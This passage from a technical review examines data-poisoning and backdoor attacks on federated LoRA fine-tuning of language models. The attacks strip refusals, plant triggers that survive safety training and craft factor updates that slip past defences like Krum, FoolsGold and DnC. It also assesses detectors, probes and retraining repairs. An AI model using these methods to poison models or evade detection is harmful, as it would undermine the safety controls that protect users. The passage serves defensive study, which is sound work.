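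After training, Ye and colleagues gave the model the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard benchmark. They counted safe answers by searching for refusal phrases and, separately, by using MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers by each method, in that order. Residual, the only rule in the table not described above, gives less weight to values that lie far from a line fitted through all the clients' values.

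| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83 / 66 | 79 / 43 | 83 / 66 | 79 / 43 |
| Plain average | 50 / 26 | 39 / 12 | 43 / 11 | 31 / 6 |
| Median | 49 / 24 | 41 / 11 | 48 / 14 | 40 / 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 46 / 26 | 41 / 14 | 42 / 10 | 32 / 6 |
| Krum | 55 / 28 | 40 / 9 | 50 / 17 | 39 / 8 |
| DnC | 56 / 25 | 41 / 7 | 49 / 12 | 46 / 9 |
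| FoolsGold | 47 / 25 | 38 / 11 | 42 / 12 | 31 / 6 |
| Residual | 48 / 24 | 38 / 11 | 44 / 10 | 32 / 6 |

The attack hardly affected ordinary use. Under plain averaging, the model's score for general helpfulness, on a ten-point scale, fell by 0.35 at most.

Ye and colleagues summarise the damage as a 70% reduction in safety. This only makes sense as a relative figure, because the largest fall in percentage points was 55, from 66 to 11 as measured by MD-Judge. In relative terms, the MD-Judge score fell by 61% to 87%.

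They also say that existing defences recovered at most 4 points, but their own results include larger recoveries. Krum recovered 5 points as measured by MD-Judge in one setting, and DnC recovered 15 as measured by phrase search in another. In a separate test with only two malicious clients, DnC raised the phrase-search score from 36% to 57%, still below the 79% the model scored without an attack.

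These small differences are hard to interpret because there is only one score per setting, and chance alone can move a score based on 520 requests by a few points. Results also seem to vary between training runs. Under plain averaging, two malicious clients did slightly more damage than three, and with one malicious client, Krum and DnC both did about 7 points worse than plain averaging. The results support the conclusion that none of the six rules came close to restoring safety, but they don't precisely establish the most safety the rules can recover.

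The design also puts the rules at a disadvantage, because attackers form a majority in about 18% of rounds. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 50 and 100 clients, keeping 30% malicious, and neither Krum nor DnC improved on the plain average by more than 6 points, as measured by MD-Judge. But the disadvantage depends more on the number of clients drawn in each round than on the total number of clients.

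### Whether harmful and ordinary answers share an objective

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the overlap mentioned earlier, in which training rewards a full, direct reply whether the model is explaining how to make a sandwich or a bomb. In an older attack on image classifiers, by contrast, an attacker who labels cats as dogs pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest clients, who label the same pictures as cats.

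This is plausible for most of an honest client's data, but it can't be true of all of it. The honest data must have contained refusals, because the model learned to refuse from somewhere. On those examples, honest and malicious clients train the model to give opposite replies to similar questions, the same conflict as with the cats and dogs. So the explanation works only if refusals are too small a part of honest training to affect the update much, which may well be the case in everyday chat logs.

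The direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who compared updates in a more varied federation of three pairs of honest clients and two pairs of malicious ones, where each pair held a different dataset. They found no visible clusters in the cosine similarities between updates, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero, although four attackers among ten clients is more than Krum's guarantee allows. However, they took these updates from the last of the 100 rounds, when the learning rate was lowest and the model had probably learned most of what it would learn, so the updates may have been mostly noise.

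If there were no clusters at all, then even two clients with the same dataset did not produce similar updates. In that case, the similarities reveal little about any client's data, and a shared objective isn't needed to explain why the attackers blended in. Tao and colleagues' classifier separated harmful from honest updates on much the same data, which also suggests that the updates differ in ways the standard rules don't detect.

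Two experiments would test the explanation:

1. Give honest clients more and more refusals while keeping everything else fixed. If shared objectives hide the attackers, they should become easier to spot as the share of refusals rises.
2. Add an attacker whose goal plainly conflicts with honest training, such as a client that trains the model to give wrong answers to ordinary questions. If Krum and DnC miss this attacker too, the shared objective can't be the main reason they fail.

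In both cases, all clients should take part in every round, and the server should compare updates from early rounds, when the model is still learning quickly.

### Honest clients with one task or two

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on the alternative explanation, that differences among honest clients hide attackers, in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They attacked four models already trained to refuse harmful requests, including LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Malicious clients again trained on unsafe examples from BeaverTails. Before fine-tuning, the models complied with fewer than 4% of harmful requests. After 20 rounds of LoRA training with malicious clients, compliance exceeded 70% in most cases.

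Li and colleagues tested defences on Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with three malicious clients and twelve honest ones. All fifteen took part in every round, so the attackers were never a majority. The honest clients either all trained on multiple-choice medical questions (MedQA), all trained on maths problems with worked solutions (MetaMathQA), or were split between the two datasets, with six clients on each. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, as judged by an OpenAI model.

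| Rule | All medicine | All maths | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

ClippedClustering shortens long updates, sorts the clients into two groups by cosine similarity and averages the larger group. It blocked the attack almost completely when the honest clients all had the same task, whichever task it was, but failed when they were split between two tasks, even though the attackers' data had not changed.

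The method's design suggests why. If it separates clients mainly into medicine and maths, the three attackers all fall into one group. That group then has nine members against six, so the server keeps it and discards the other six clients, all of them honest.

DnC seems to have made a similar mistake in the mixed federation, probably dropping updates from medical clients and keeping the attackers'. This is the risk described earlier for hospitals and law firms. The resulting model answered 52.0% of medical questions correctly, down from 56.9% before any training, but its maths score was the highest of the five.

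These results suggest that updates trained on harmful answers can sometimes be distinguished from honest ones. The medical result alone would be compatible with a shared objective, since multiple-choice questions don't teach a model to reply at length. But worked maths solutions do teach this, and ClippedClustering still caught the attackers there. The comparison between separate and mixed tasks is probably the clearest evidence from a language model that differences between honest clients help attackers hide.

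Differences in the clients' data don't explain all the results in the table. Both medians failed even when all the honest clients shared a task. In the all-maths federation, the attack was much more successful with DnC than with no defence, and it isn't clear why. The defence tests also cover only one model.

### Testing what a client's model does

A server can also run a client's model instead of comparing its update with others. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Cloud*, describe two checks of this kind:

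- The task performance check measures how well the model does its intended job after a client's update, and rejects updates that make it do badly.
- The harmful output check puts malicious requests to the model and rejects the update if the model complies.

The performance check resembles the tests on validation data that Fang and colleagues tried on image classifiers. It should catch attacks that lower accuracy, as AugMP does, but might miss Ye and colleagues' attack, which hardly affected helpfulness. The harmful output check suits that attack much better, because the attacker wants the model to comply with any harmful request, and the server can test this by sending the model harmful requests of its own.

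Tang and colleagues report that the checks work against straightforward attempts to remove refusals. But in experiments on three safety-trained models, a single stealthier attacker using a secret trigger got past both checks, with an attack success rate of 80% and a detection rate of 7%.

Neither check depends on honest updates forming a cluster, so a mixture of hospitals and law firms causes less trouble here than for Krum or DnC. But a check for harmful outputs could easily reject some honest clients, such as the firm that tests networks for weaknesses.

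The server would also have to compare each client's model with the global model the client started from, to see whether the client made it worse. If earlier attacks have already weakened the global model's refusals, an honest client's model will comply with harmful requests too.

Behaviour tests also take a lot of computation. In a federation like Ye and colleagues', with three clients in each of 100 rounds, testing every client's model on all 520 AdvBench requests would mean generating and judging 156,000 answers. The server also has to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

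### Retraining the combined model

In Ye and colleagues' own defence, the server trains the combined model further after federated training ends, without trying to identify attackers. This training runs for 500 steps on 1,000 of the server's own examples. Some pair harmful questions with refusals, while others pair ordinary questions with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. The server can take these examples from existing datasets or generate them with either an outside model or the attacked model itself. To generate the safety examples, it prompts the chosen model for harmful questions, then for a safe answer to each, with a reminder that the question is dangerous.

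The table gives the percentage of safe answers by MD-Judge.

| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 | 43.3 |
| After the attack | 26.0 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Retrained on existing data | 44.2 | 17.5 | 34.3 | 13.3 |
| Retrained on an outside model's data | 84.2 | 82.1 | 83.1 | 72.5 |
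| Retrained on its own data | 72.9 | 57.7 | 72.7 | 62.1 |

Ye and colleagues report that safety retraining raised scores by at most 69 points, but the largest gain in their results is 72 points, with LMSYS-Chat and generated data. The 69-point figure comes from WildChat with BeaverTails, where the score rose from 12.3% to 82.1%. The unattacked model scored 43.3%, so only 31 points of that rise undo damage from the attack. The rest comes from additional safety training, as the same retraining also raised the unattacked model's score to 74.6%.

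The choice of examples mattered a great deal, as existing data recovered only 5 points in the setting where generated data recovered 70. More surprisingly, the attacked model could produce useful examples for its own repair, although the reminder about danger presumably helped.

Retraining worked with one to four malicious clients among ten, and on a second model, Mistral-7B. The choice of aggregation rule then made little difference. When Ye and colleagues retrained after each of the six rules and after plain averaging, all seven models ended between 82% and 88%. The server needs only the final model, so this defence is compatible with secure aggregation. But it doesn't identify the attackers, who can join the next training run.

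Helpfulness usually fell only slightly in these experiments. With an outside model's data, the helpfulness score fell by 0.2 points out of ten for WildChat with BeaverTails and barely fell in the run with the largest gain. It fell by 0.4 points in one run where the model generated its own examples. The test covers general tasks, so it would reveal little about whether the retrained model also refuses the network-testing firm's legitimate questions.

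Li and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy. They included three malicious clients for about the first five rounds, continued with ordinary training on medical questions, and trained only on safe examples in the last few rounds. Attack success rose as high as 65% and stayed roughly level during the ordinary training. The safe examples restored the refusals, and attack success dropped below 10%. For LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy fell by up to 3% on medical questions and by 20% on maths, which the clients had not trained on. Li and colleagues describe the medical loss as significant, but the maths loss was larger.

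### A trigger the server does not know

Retraining works on Ye and colleagues' attack because the server can easily provoke the bad behaviour. The attacked model tends to comply with harmful questions, and the server can correct this by training it on refusals. A backdoored model complies only when the trigger is present and already refuses the same questions without it. Training it on those refusals therefore changes little, and any effect on the triggered behaviour is incidental.

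Ye and colleagues did not test a backdoor, so the evidence on backdoors comes from other kinds of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one in pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run the attacker's program whenever a certain company's name appeared in a file path. All the later training data was clean. For the model with four billion parameters, the attack success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3% after training on safety preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The agent almost never ran the program on clean requests, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

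That backdoor has nothing to do with refusals, which safety training targets more directly. Backdoors that switch off refusals seem to weaken more, but they often survive:

- In *AdvBDGen* (2024), three passes of safety training reduced the success rate of a fixed trigger from 61% to 43%, and that of a trigger that varied with the prompt from 49% to 35%.
- *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) covers a system in which each participant trains some of the layers of Llama 3.2 1B. A backdoor added gradually worked up to 94% of the time and still more than 60% of the time after safety training. When the attacker added all of it at the start, safety training erased it.
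- *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises work in which poisoned pretraining text had four different goals. Three of them clearly survived later training, while the attack on refusals persisted less strongly.

So the retraining that Ye and colleagues recommend would probably weaken a refusal backdoor, but an operator couldn't rely on it to remove one. The operator also couldn't easily measure what remained of the backdoor without the trigger.

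More specialised repairs may do better. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) introduces a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. The defender plants some known backdoors, which makes the model represent the unknown backdoor in a similar way. The defender then trains the model to give normal answers when the known triggers appear, and this also weakens the unknown backdoor. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A federated server could in principle apply this method after aggregation. But attackers are adapting too. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) reports a backdoor that withstood renewed safety training and every other defence tested, with an average success rate of 96.5%.

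### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the attack worked much better on larger models. The table gives attack success after all the clean training. The trigger in the last column was a rare string of characters instead of the company name.

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
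| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent ran the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts. The average chance per attempt could therefore be as low as about 8% for the largest model and 0.4% for the smallest. The trend is still clear, and it held for every type of poisoned text that Hu and colleagues tried. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

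All three models were trained on the same amount of text. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, which might dilute the poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that roughly the same number of poisoned examples is enough at every model size, even when they make up a smaller share of the data. It also cites earlier work that found larger models more susceptible.

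However, these studies all used centralised training, in which one developer trained each model on one pool of text, with no clients and no updates for a server to compare. They suggest that a larger model learns and keeps a backdoor more readily, but they can't show that a malicious client's update is harder to detect. Hu and colleagues also poisoned at most 0.1% of the text, while attackers in Ye and colleagues' federation held 30% of the examples. An attacker with that much harmful data may succeed even against a small model.

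The federated experiments don't settle the question of model size. Ye and colleagues tested two models, both with about seven billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested four models with about three to seven billion parameters, but these come from different families, so any difference between them could have causes other than size. In Cai and colleagues' tests on news articles, the largest model lost the least accuracy.

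Li and colleagues' results show that an update with few parameters can still do serious damage. They compared LoRA with two methods that train far fewer parameters. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LoRA trained 40.0 million parameters, while a method that adjusts only the model's normalisation layers trained 0.3 million, fewer than the small digit-recognition network of 2016. Across the models, attack success was typically 40 to 60% with the smaller methods and more than 70% in most cases with LoRA.

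LoRA was also the only one of the three methods that consistently improved the models' medical answers. Its extra parameters may make it better at learning whatever the clients teach, be it medicine or compliance with harmful requests. Li and colleagues tested the aggregation rules only with LoRA, so their experiments don't show whether attackers are easier to catch when updates contain fewer parameters.

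## Low-rank updates and what the server measures

A distance or similarity rule assumes that two updates with similar numbers have similar effects on the model. This assumption is weaker under LoRA because a client sends two factors, A and B, but each adapted layer changes by their product, BA. Most of the defences tested on language models compare the factors rather than the product.

### Different factors, same product

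Suppose each factor is a single number. One client sends B = 1 and A = 1, and another sends B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so the two clients would change the model identically. Yet the cosine similarity between the pairs is −1, so a similarity-based rule would treat them as opposites. If the server averages the factors separately, it gets 0 for both, and the model doesn't change.

The second case in the table, from *FedRot-LoRA* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows that milder mismatches do little harm. In the third, the factors look almost identical, but one product is three times the other.

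| First client (B, A) | Second client (B, A) | Products | Cosine between factors | Product of averaged factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 and 1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.67) | 1 and 1 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| (0.1, 10) | (0.3, 10) | 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 2 |

In general, for any invertible r × r matrix R,

(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so a client can replace B with BR and A with R⁻¹A without changing the model. Zhang, Kim and colleagues study the case where R is a rotation.

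Honest clients rarely end up as far apart as the first pair, because they start from the same factors. The server usually sends everyone the same random A and a zero B. The first training step then changes only B, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B, which is zero. When each factor is a single number, plain gradient descent in very small steps keeps A² − B² constant. So clients that start at A = 1 and B = 0 and reach a product of 1 all end near A = 1.27 and B = 0.79, whatever their data. At higher ranks, this argument doesn't rule out factors that differ by a rotation.

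The common start matters because, as *ILoRA* (2025) warns, clients that each draw their own random A adapt the model in conflicting directions, which distorts the first aggregation. Long local training could also make the clients' factors diverge. Ye and colleagues' clients trained for only ten steps between rounds, so mismatched factors probably explain little of Krum's failure in their experiments.

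### The error from averaging factors separately

The standard way to combine LoRA updates, called FedIT, averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. The product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products. With equal weights, the difference is

average of BᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā = average of (Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā)

where B̄ and Ā are the averaged factors. This error vanishes if all clients have the same A or the same B. It tends to grow as both factors differ more between clients, and *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) says that it grows with heterogeneity.

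In *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) measured the averaging error on RoBERTa, a language model with up to 355 million parameters. The error was larger when clients trained for ten passes over their data between rounds rather than three, and it shrank over successive rounds. All the clients were honest, so part of the damage that a poisoning experiment attributes to attackers could come from the averaging itself. Researchers could measure that part by running the same averaging without attackers.

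### Gradient assembly poisoning

An attacker can also try to exploit a server that checks each factor separately but not their product. Suppose honest factors are close to 1 and the server rejects any factor that differs from 1 by more than 0.1. An honest client might send (1.1, 0.9), with a product of 0.99, while an attacker can send (1.1, 1.1), with a product of 1.21. Both of the attacker's factors pass, but their deviations reinforce each other. The limits on the factors still keep the product between 0.81 and 1.21, so the attacker has to build up a larger change over many rounds.

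Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, call their version of this attack gradient assembly poisoning (GAP). It has four steps:

1. Before joining, the attacker fine-tunes its own copy of the model to give wrong answers to chosen prompts and otherwise behave normally. This produces a target A and a target B.
2. In each round, it estimates how far honest factors move between rounds and how far they lie from their mean.
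3. It picks an A and a B that bring the averaged factors as close as possible to the targets while staying within those limits.
4. The server averages the factors separately and multiplies the results, which moves the model towards the target behaviour.

The second step is difficult because Dong and colleagues' formula for the limits needs individual clients' factors. They say the attacker uses only what the server broadcasts, which doesn't include those factors.

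They tested GAP on five models, which they fine-tuned on a public set of 15,000 instructions and answers. Two of the ten clients were malicious, and all ten took part in every round. In the table below, BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower is better. Each cell gives the result without the attack, then with it.

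| Model | BLEU | Perplexity | Grammar errors per answer | Openly malicious answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80, 0.71 | 14.9, 30.4 | 5.1, 5.1 | 1.4%, 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77, 0.83 | 21.6, 33.7 | 4.9, 4.0 | 0.4%, 3.7% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81, 0.81 | 18.0, 38.0 | 5.1, 5.3 | 3.1%, 5.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76, 0.57 | 21.3, 70.1 | 3.9, 13.3 | 0.3%, 5.6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69, 0.66 | 5.9, 5.2 | 4.2, 7.4 | 0.0%, 0.7% |

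Dong and colleagues summarise the damage as a fall in BLEU of up to 14.5% and a rise in factual and grammatical errors of more than 800%, with 92.6% of long answers keeping their length. None of these figures is a good guide to the results:

- The 14.5% is a fall from 0.83 to 0.71 that they attribute to LLaMA-13B. In their own table that model's score rises, and the largest fall is ChatGLM's, at 25%.
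- The 800% comes from LLaMA-7B's answers about geography and engineering, where the share of corrupted answers rose from 0.81% to 7.56%. That is about seven percentage points. Grammar errors rose by at most 240%.
- The 92.6% is roughly the share of answers under attack that had at least ten words. Without the attack the share was about 92%, so GAP didn't cut answers short. But length says nothing about whether an answer is correct or readable, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

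The clearest sign of harm is that openly malicious answers increased in all five models. The increase was modest, and LLaMA-33B scored 3.1% without any attacker, which suggests that the measure also counts some harmless answers. Perplexity at least doubled in three of the models, so an operator who tracked it might well have noticed a problem.

GAP got past the three detectors that Dong and colleagues tried. A limit on the length of each factor caught no attackers, which is unsurprising because GAP is designed to respect such limits. FoolsGold, which is weak against attackers whose updates don't resemble each other, caught 1.2% of attackers and wrongly flagged 2.1% of honest clients. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers along the main directions of variation, caught no attackers and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest clients. Neither Krum nor the median was among the three.

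The experiments also don't show that the attack depends on the split into factors. GAP moves A and B towards their targets separately, and the product doesn't appear in its objective. An attacker could move an ordinary update towards a target within similar limits. One could isolate the role of the factors by running GAP against a server that inspects or averages products. Dong and colleagues propose inspecting products as a defence but don't test it.

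### Comparing products

They also warn that inspecting products gives up some of LoRA's efficiency. But a server that needs only distances and cosines doesn't have to write out the 1.07 billion entries in a client's products for rank-32 LLaMA2-7B adapters. The dot product of two clients' products is

⟨BᵢAᵢ, BⱼAⱼ⟩ = trace[(BᵢᵀBⱼ)(AⱼAᵢᵀ)]

and both brackets are only 32 × 32. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this takes about 8 million multiplications per pair of clients, while writing out a single product takes 537 million. The same shortcut works after subtracting the global model's product. Krum, FoolsGold and cosine filters could all use it, but the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean need every entry.

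*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses a related shortcut to screen finished adapters. It replaces each product with an r × r matrix that has the same non-zero singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

Singular values alone may not show what an adapter was trained to do. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that the size and shape of the product were not enough to identify this, and that the method also had to compare the product's main directions with those of adapters known to be healthy. A federated server would need trusted adapters to make the same comparison.

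If the server compares products but averages the factors separately, an attacker can still corrupt the model. Suppose four honest clients send (1, 1) and an attacker sends (−1, −1). Every product is 1, so the attacker passes any check on products. But the averaged factors are 0.6 and 0.6, so the model changes by 0.36 instead of 1. The server therefore has to combine the updates in the same form it checks, or align the factors before averaging them.

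Zhang, Kim and colleagues offer a way to align the clients' factors, designed to improve accuracy among honest clients. Each client rotates its factors to match the previous global A in one round and the previous global B in the next, which leaves their product unchanged. A malicious client could skip this step, but the server has everything it needs to do the rotation itself. Rotation can't undo a change of scale, though, such as multiplying A by ten and dividing B by ten.

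### Exact aggregation and frozen factors

FedEx-LoRA, the method that Singhal and colleagues propose, removes the averaging error. The server averages A and B as usual, calculates the error and adds it to the frozen weights:

W₀ ← W₀ + (average of BᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā)

The model then changes by exactly the average of the clients' products, and clients continue training from the averaged factors. FFA-LoRA avoids the error more simply, by freezing A so that clients train only B. The table compares the accuracy of the methods when all three clients are honest. The first two columns cover school maths problems, and the third shows the average over eight tests of common sense.

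| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 62.8% | 76.3% | 86.4% |
| Factors averaged separately | 56.9% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| A frozen | 56.4% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| Exact aggregation | 62.6% | 76.2% | 86.0% |

Exact aggregation almost matches training on pooled data, but the server has to send every client the correction, which grows with the number of clients. With ten clients at rank 32, the correction can have rank 320, which takes up to ten times as many numbers as one client's update. In tests by Singhal and colleagues, the extra communication was only 2 to 8% of the total, because there were few clients and most of the traffic was the initial download of the model. The server can instead send a shortened correction, which introduces some error. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) also aggregates products and recovers a low-rank adapter without forming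 the full matrix.

Freezing A lowers accuracy more in some tasks but makes inspection much easier. When all clients share A, their products differ only through B. A random 32 × 4,096 matrix stretches all directions equally to within about 9%, so distances between B matrices are nearly proportional to distances between products. A server could then run Krum on B alone and get almost the same result as on the products. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) trains A and B in alternate rounds and reports better results than with A permanently frozen. "Robust" in the title means robust to fewer trainable parameters or more clients, not to attacks.

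Neither remedy is a defence on its own. Exact aggregation is still a plain average, with all its weaknesses, and a client can put a harmful change into B while A stays frozen. Both remedies make the server's measurements meaningful, but the server still needs a robust aggregation rule, and honest clients with different data still send different products of B and A.

### Robust rules built for LoRA

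*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that uses the product of each client's low-rank matrices. The server reconstructs this product, subtracts the global one and compresses the difference with a small neural network. It then groups each client with its nearest neighbours and trains a graph autoencoder to reproduce the groups. The server gives less weight to clients that the autoencoder reproduces badly or whose compressed updates have changed sharply since the previous round. Two of the researchers, Kai Li and Hanlin Cai, also worked on AugMP.

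They tested this rule, HMP-GAE, with five honest and two malicious clients. The table gives accuracy averaged over 50 rounds.

| Rule | AG News, Qwen2.5 0.5B | AG News, Llama 3.2 1.2B | Yahoo!, Qwen2.5 0.5B | Yahoo!, Llama 3.2 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.7% | 89.2% | 54.1% | 62.5% |
| FoolsGold | 88.0% | 89.6% | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| FLTrust | 87.5% | 90.2% | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| HMP-GAE | 89.0% | 91.4% | 61.1% | 66.5% |

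HMP-GAE beat the best older rule by only about one percentage point in each setting, but the weights are more informative. On AG News, HMP-GAE reduced both attackers' weights to about zero and kept all five honest clients. Multi-Krum let attackers through in some rounds, and FoolsGold suppressed them but also excluded one honest client for most of the training. However, the comparison includes neither a plain average nor a run without attackers, so it doesn't show how much damage the attackers would have done without a defence.

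It is also unclear whether the experiments tested products. The method section describes reconstructing them, but according to the description of the experiments, the server's input was the flattened low-rank update that clients upload, which suggests that they tested the factors instead. HMP-GAE averages factors in either case, so an attacker who uploads flipped factors with a harmless product could exploit the gap described above.

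The method would be difficult to scale to products from larger models, because the first layer of the server's network takes the entire reconstructed update as input. For an update with 1.07 billion entries, that layer would need 17 billion weights to output only 16 numbers. That is more than twice as many weights as LLaMA2-7B has.

*Thermo-FL* (2026) adapts simpler checks to clients that send only part of their LoRA parameters. It rejects updates that are too long or point away from the recent global trend, clips individual values, and doesn't count missing values as zeros. *Thermo-FL* argues that these steps limit an attacker's influence, but doesn't present its analysis as a full security proof.

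*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes Horus, a defence that uses only A to detect attackers. It flags clients whose A has an unusual pattern of singular values, which rotating the factors doesn't change. In tests on image classifiers with ten clients, two of them malicious, Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 combinations of dataset, attack and data split. But its suggested threshold, the 95th percentile of the clients' scores, normally flags exactly one of the ten clients, so it would miss at least one of two attackers in every round and remove an honest client when there were no attackers. Its accuracy must come partly from its second stage, which gives less weight to clients whose main direction differs from the previous global one.

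An attacker who knew the rule could also train A honestly and put the harmful change in B. Zhang, Li and colleagues avoided B because it varied so much between honest clients that it caused false alarms, but Tao and colleagues' classifier for language models uses it. Both choices may suit their settings, since Horus must handle clients with entirely different kinds of network, while Tao and colleagues' clients all adapt the same model.

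## Detection rates measured on seven- and eight-billion-parameter models

Safety scores and accuracy show how much harm reaches a model, but not why a defence failed. The defence may have missed the attackers, or it may have removed so many honest clients that the remaining attackers gained weight in the aggregate. Two rates distinguish these cases. The true positive rate is the share of malicious clients that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. The two rates would be about equal for a detector that flagged clients at random.

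Tao et al. and Chen et al. measured detection rates in federations that fine-tune models with seven or eight billion parameters. Both report that the older rules barely help, while their own detectors catch nearly every attacker.

### A classifier trained on labelled updates

Tao and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the same datasets that Ye and colleagues had used to remove refusals. Three of the ten clients were malicious, and the server drew three clients in each of 100 rounds. Their defence, Safe-FedLLM, relies on a probe, a small classifier that takes some of a model's parameters as input. It works as follows:

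1. Before the federation starts, the server simulates honest and malicious clients and records how their B matrices change during local training.
2. From each record it keeps only the B matrices of the model's first layer, writes the changes out as one vector and scales that vector to length 1.
3. It fits a logistic regression to the labelled vectors. This gives a list of weights a and a constant c.
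4. During the real training, it computes a probability of malice for each client and reduces the weight of suspicious ones.

The probability is

s = σ(a · x + c), with x = ΔB / ‖ΔB‖

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.8 counts as malicious. If clients adapt the query and value matrices, x has 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 entries for Llama, about 1.2% of the update.

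Because x has length 1, a · x is the cosine similarity between x and a, multiplied by a constant. The probe is therefore a similarity-based rule too. Unlike the older rules, it takes its reference direction from labelled examples instead of from the other clients, so it doesn't flag an honest client merely for disagreeing with the majority.

The probe has three variants. The step variant scores the client's adapter after each local training step, the client variant scores only the final update, and the shadow variant scores a second adapter that each client trains separately. The table gives the percentage of answers judged safe by phrase search and by MD-Judge, in that order. The harmful data is BeaverTails and the honest data is LMSYS-Chat. LASA, the only rule not described above, sparsifies the updates and filters them layer by layer.

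| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.8 / 75.8 | 97.7 / 96.2 |
| Plain average | 51.7 / 14.8 | 60.8 / 44.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5 / 11.4 | 60.4 / 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2 / 20.6 | 72.9 / 59.0 |
| FoolsGold | 53.3 / 18.1 | 72.1 / 61.0 |
| DnC | 60.0 / 16.9 | 80.6 / 67.1 |
| FLAME | 52.5 / 18.5 | 77.9 / 61.2 |
| LASA | 61.7 / 16.7 | 67.5 / 49.8 |
| Probe, step | 88.9 / 76.4 | 70.4 / 58.5 |
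| Probe, client | 84.4 / 66.0 | 69.0 / 56.7 |
| Probe, shadow | 91.9 / 77.1 | 97.9 / 96.9 |

Every variant of the probe did far better than every older rule on Llama, but only the shadow variant did so on Qwen. Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, DnC and FLAME all beat the other two variants on Qwen, although those variants did better than those four rules with the three other pairs of datasets.

On Qwen, the best older rule recovered 44% to 58% of the MD-Judge score that the attack had removed, depending on the datasets. On Llama, it never recovered more than 10%. Parameter count can't explain this difference, because the two models are about the same size and their updates probably are too (about 2.5 million numbers for Qwen if clients adapt the same two matrices, against 3.4 million for Llama). Qwen also gave more safe answers than Llama without an attack, so its refusals may have been harder to remove.

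### Three clients in a round

The sampling scheme puts the older rules at a disadvantage, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments. With three clients in a round, Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one attacker, but 85 of the 120 possible draws (71%) include at least one. In some rounds, attackers are the majority.

The probe scores each client separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. If two of the three clients are malicious, it can still give nearly all the weight to the third. The server can also skip a round, which none of the older rules allowed. It does so when the average weight falls below 0.2, so a round with three attackers should leave the model unchanged.

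Some of the probe's advantage therefore comes from the number of clients per round. Tao and colleagues could have measured how much by letting all ten clients take part in every round, which would have put three attackers within Krum's limit.

### How many decisions the rates cover

The table shows how often the probe flagged clients on Llama when three clients were malicious, across the four dataset pairs. For the step and shadow variants, the rates count training steps instead of whole updates.

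| Variant | Malicious flagged | Honest flagged |
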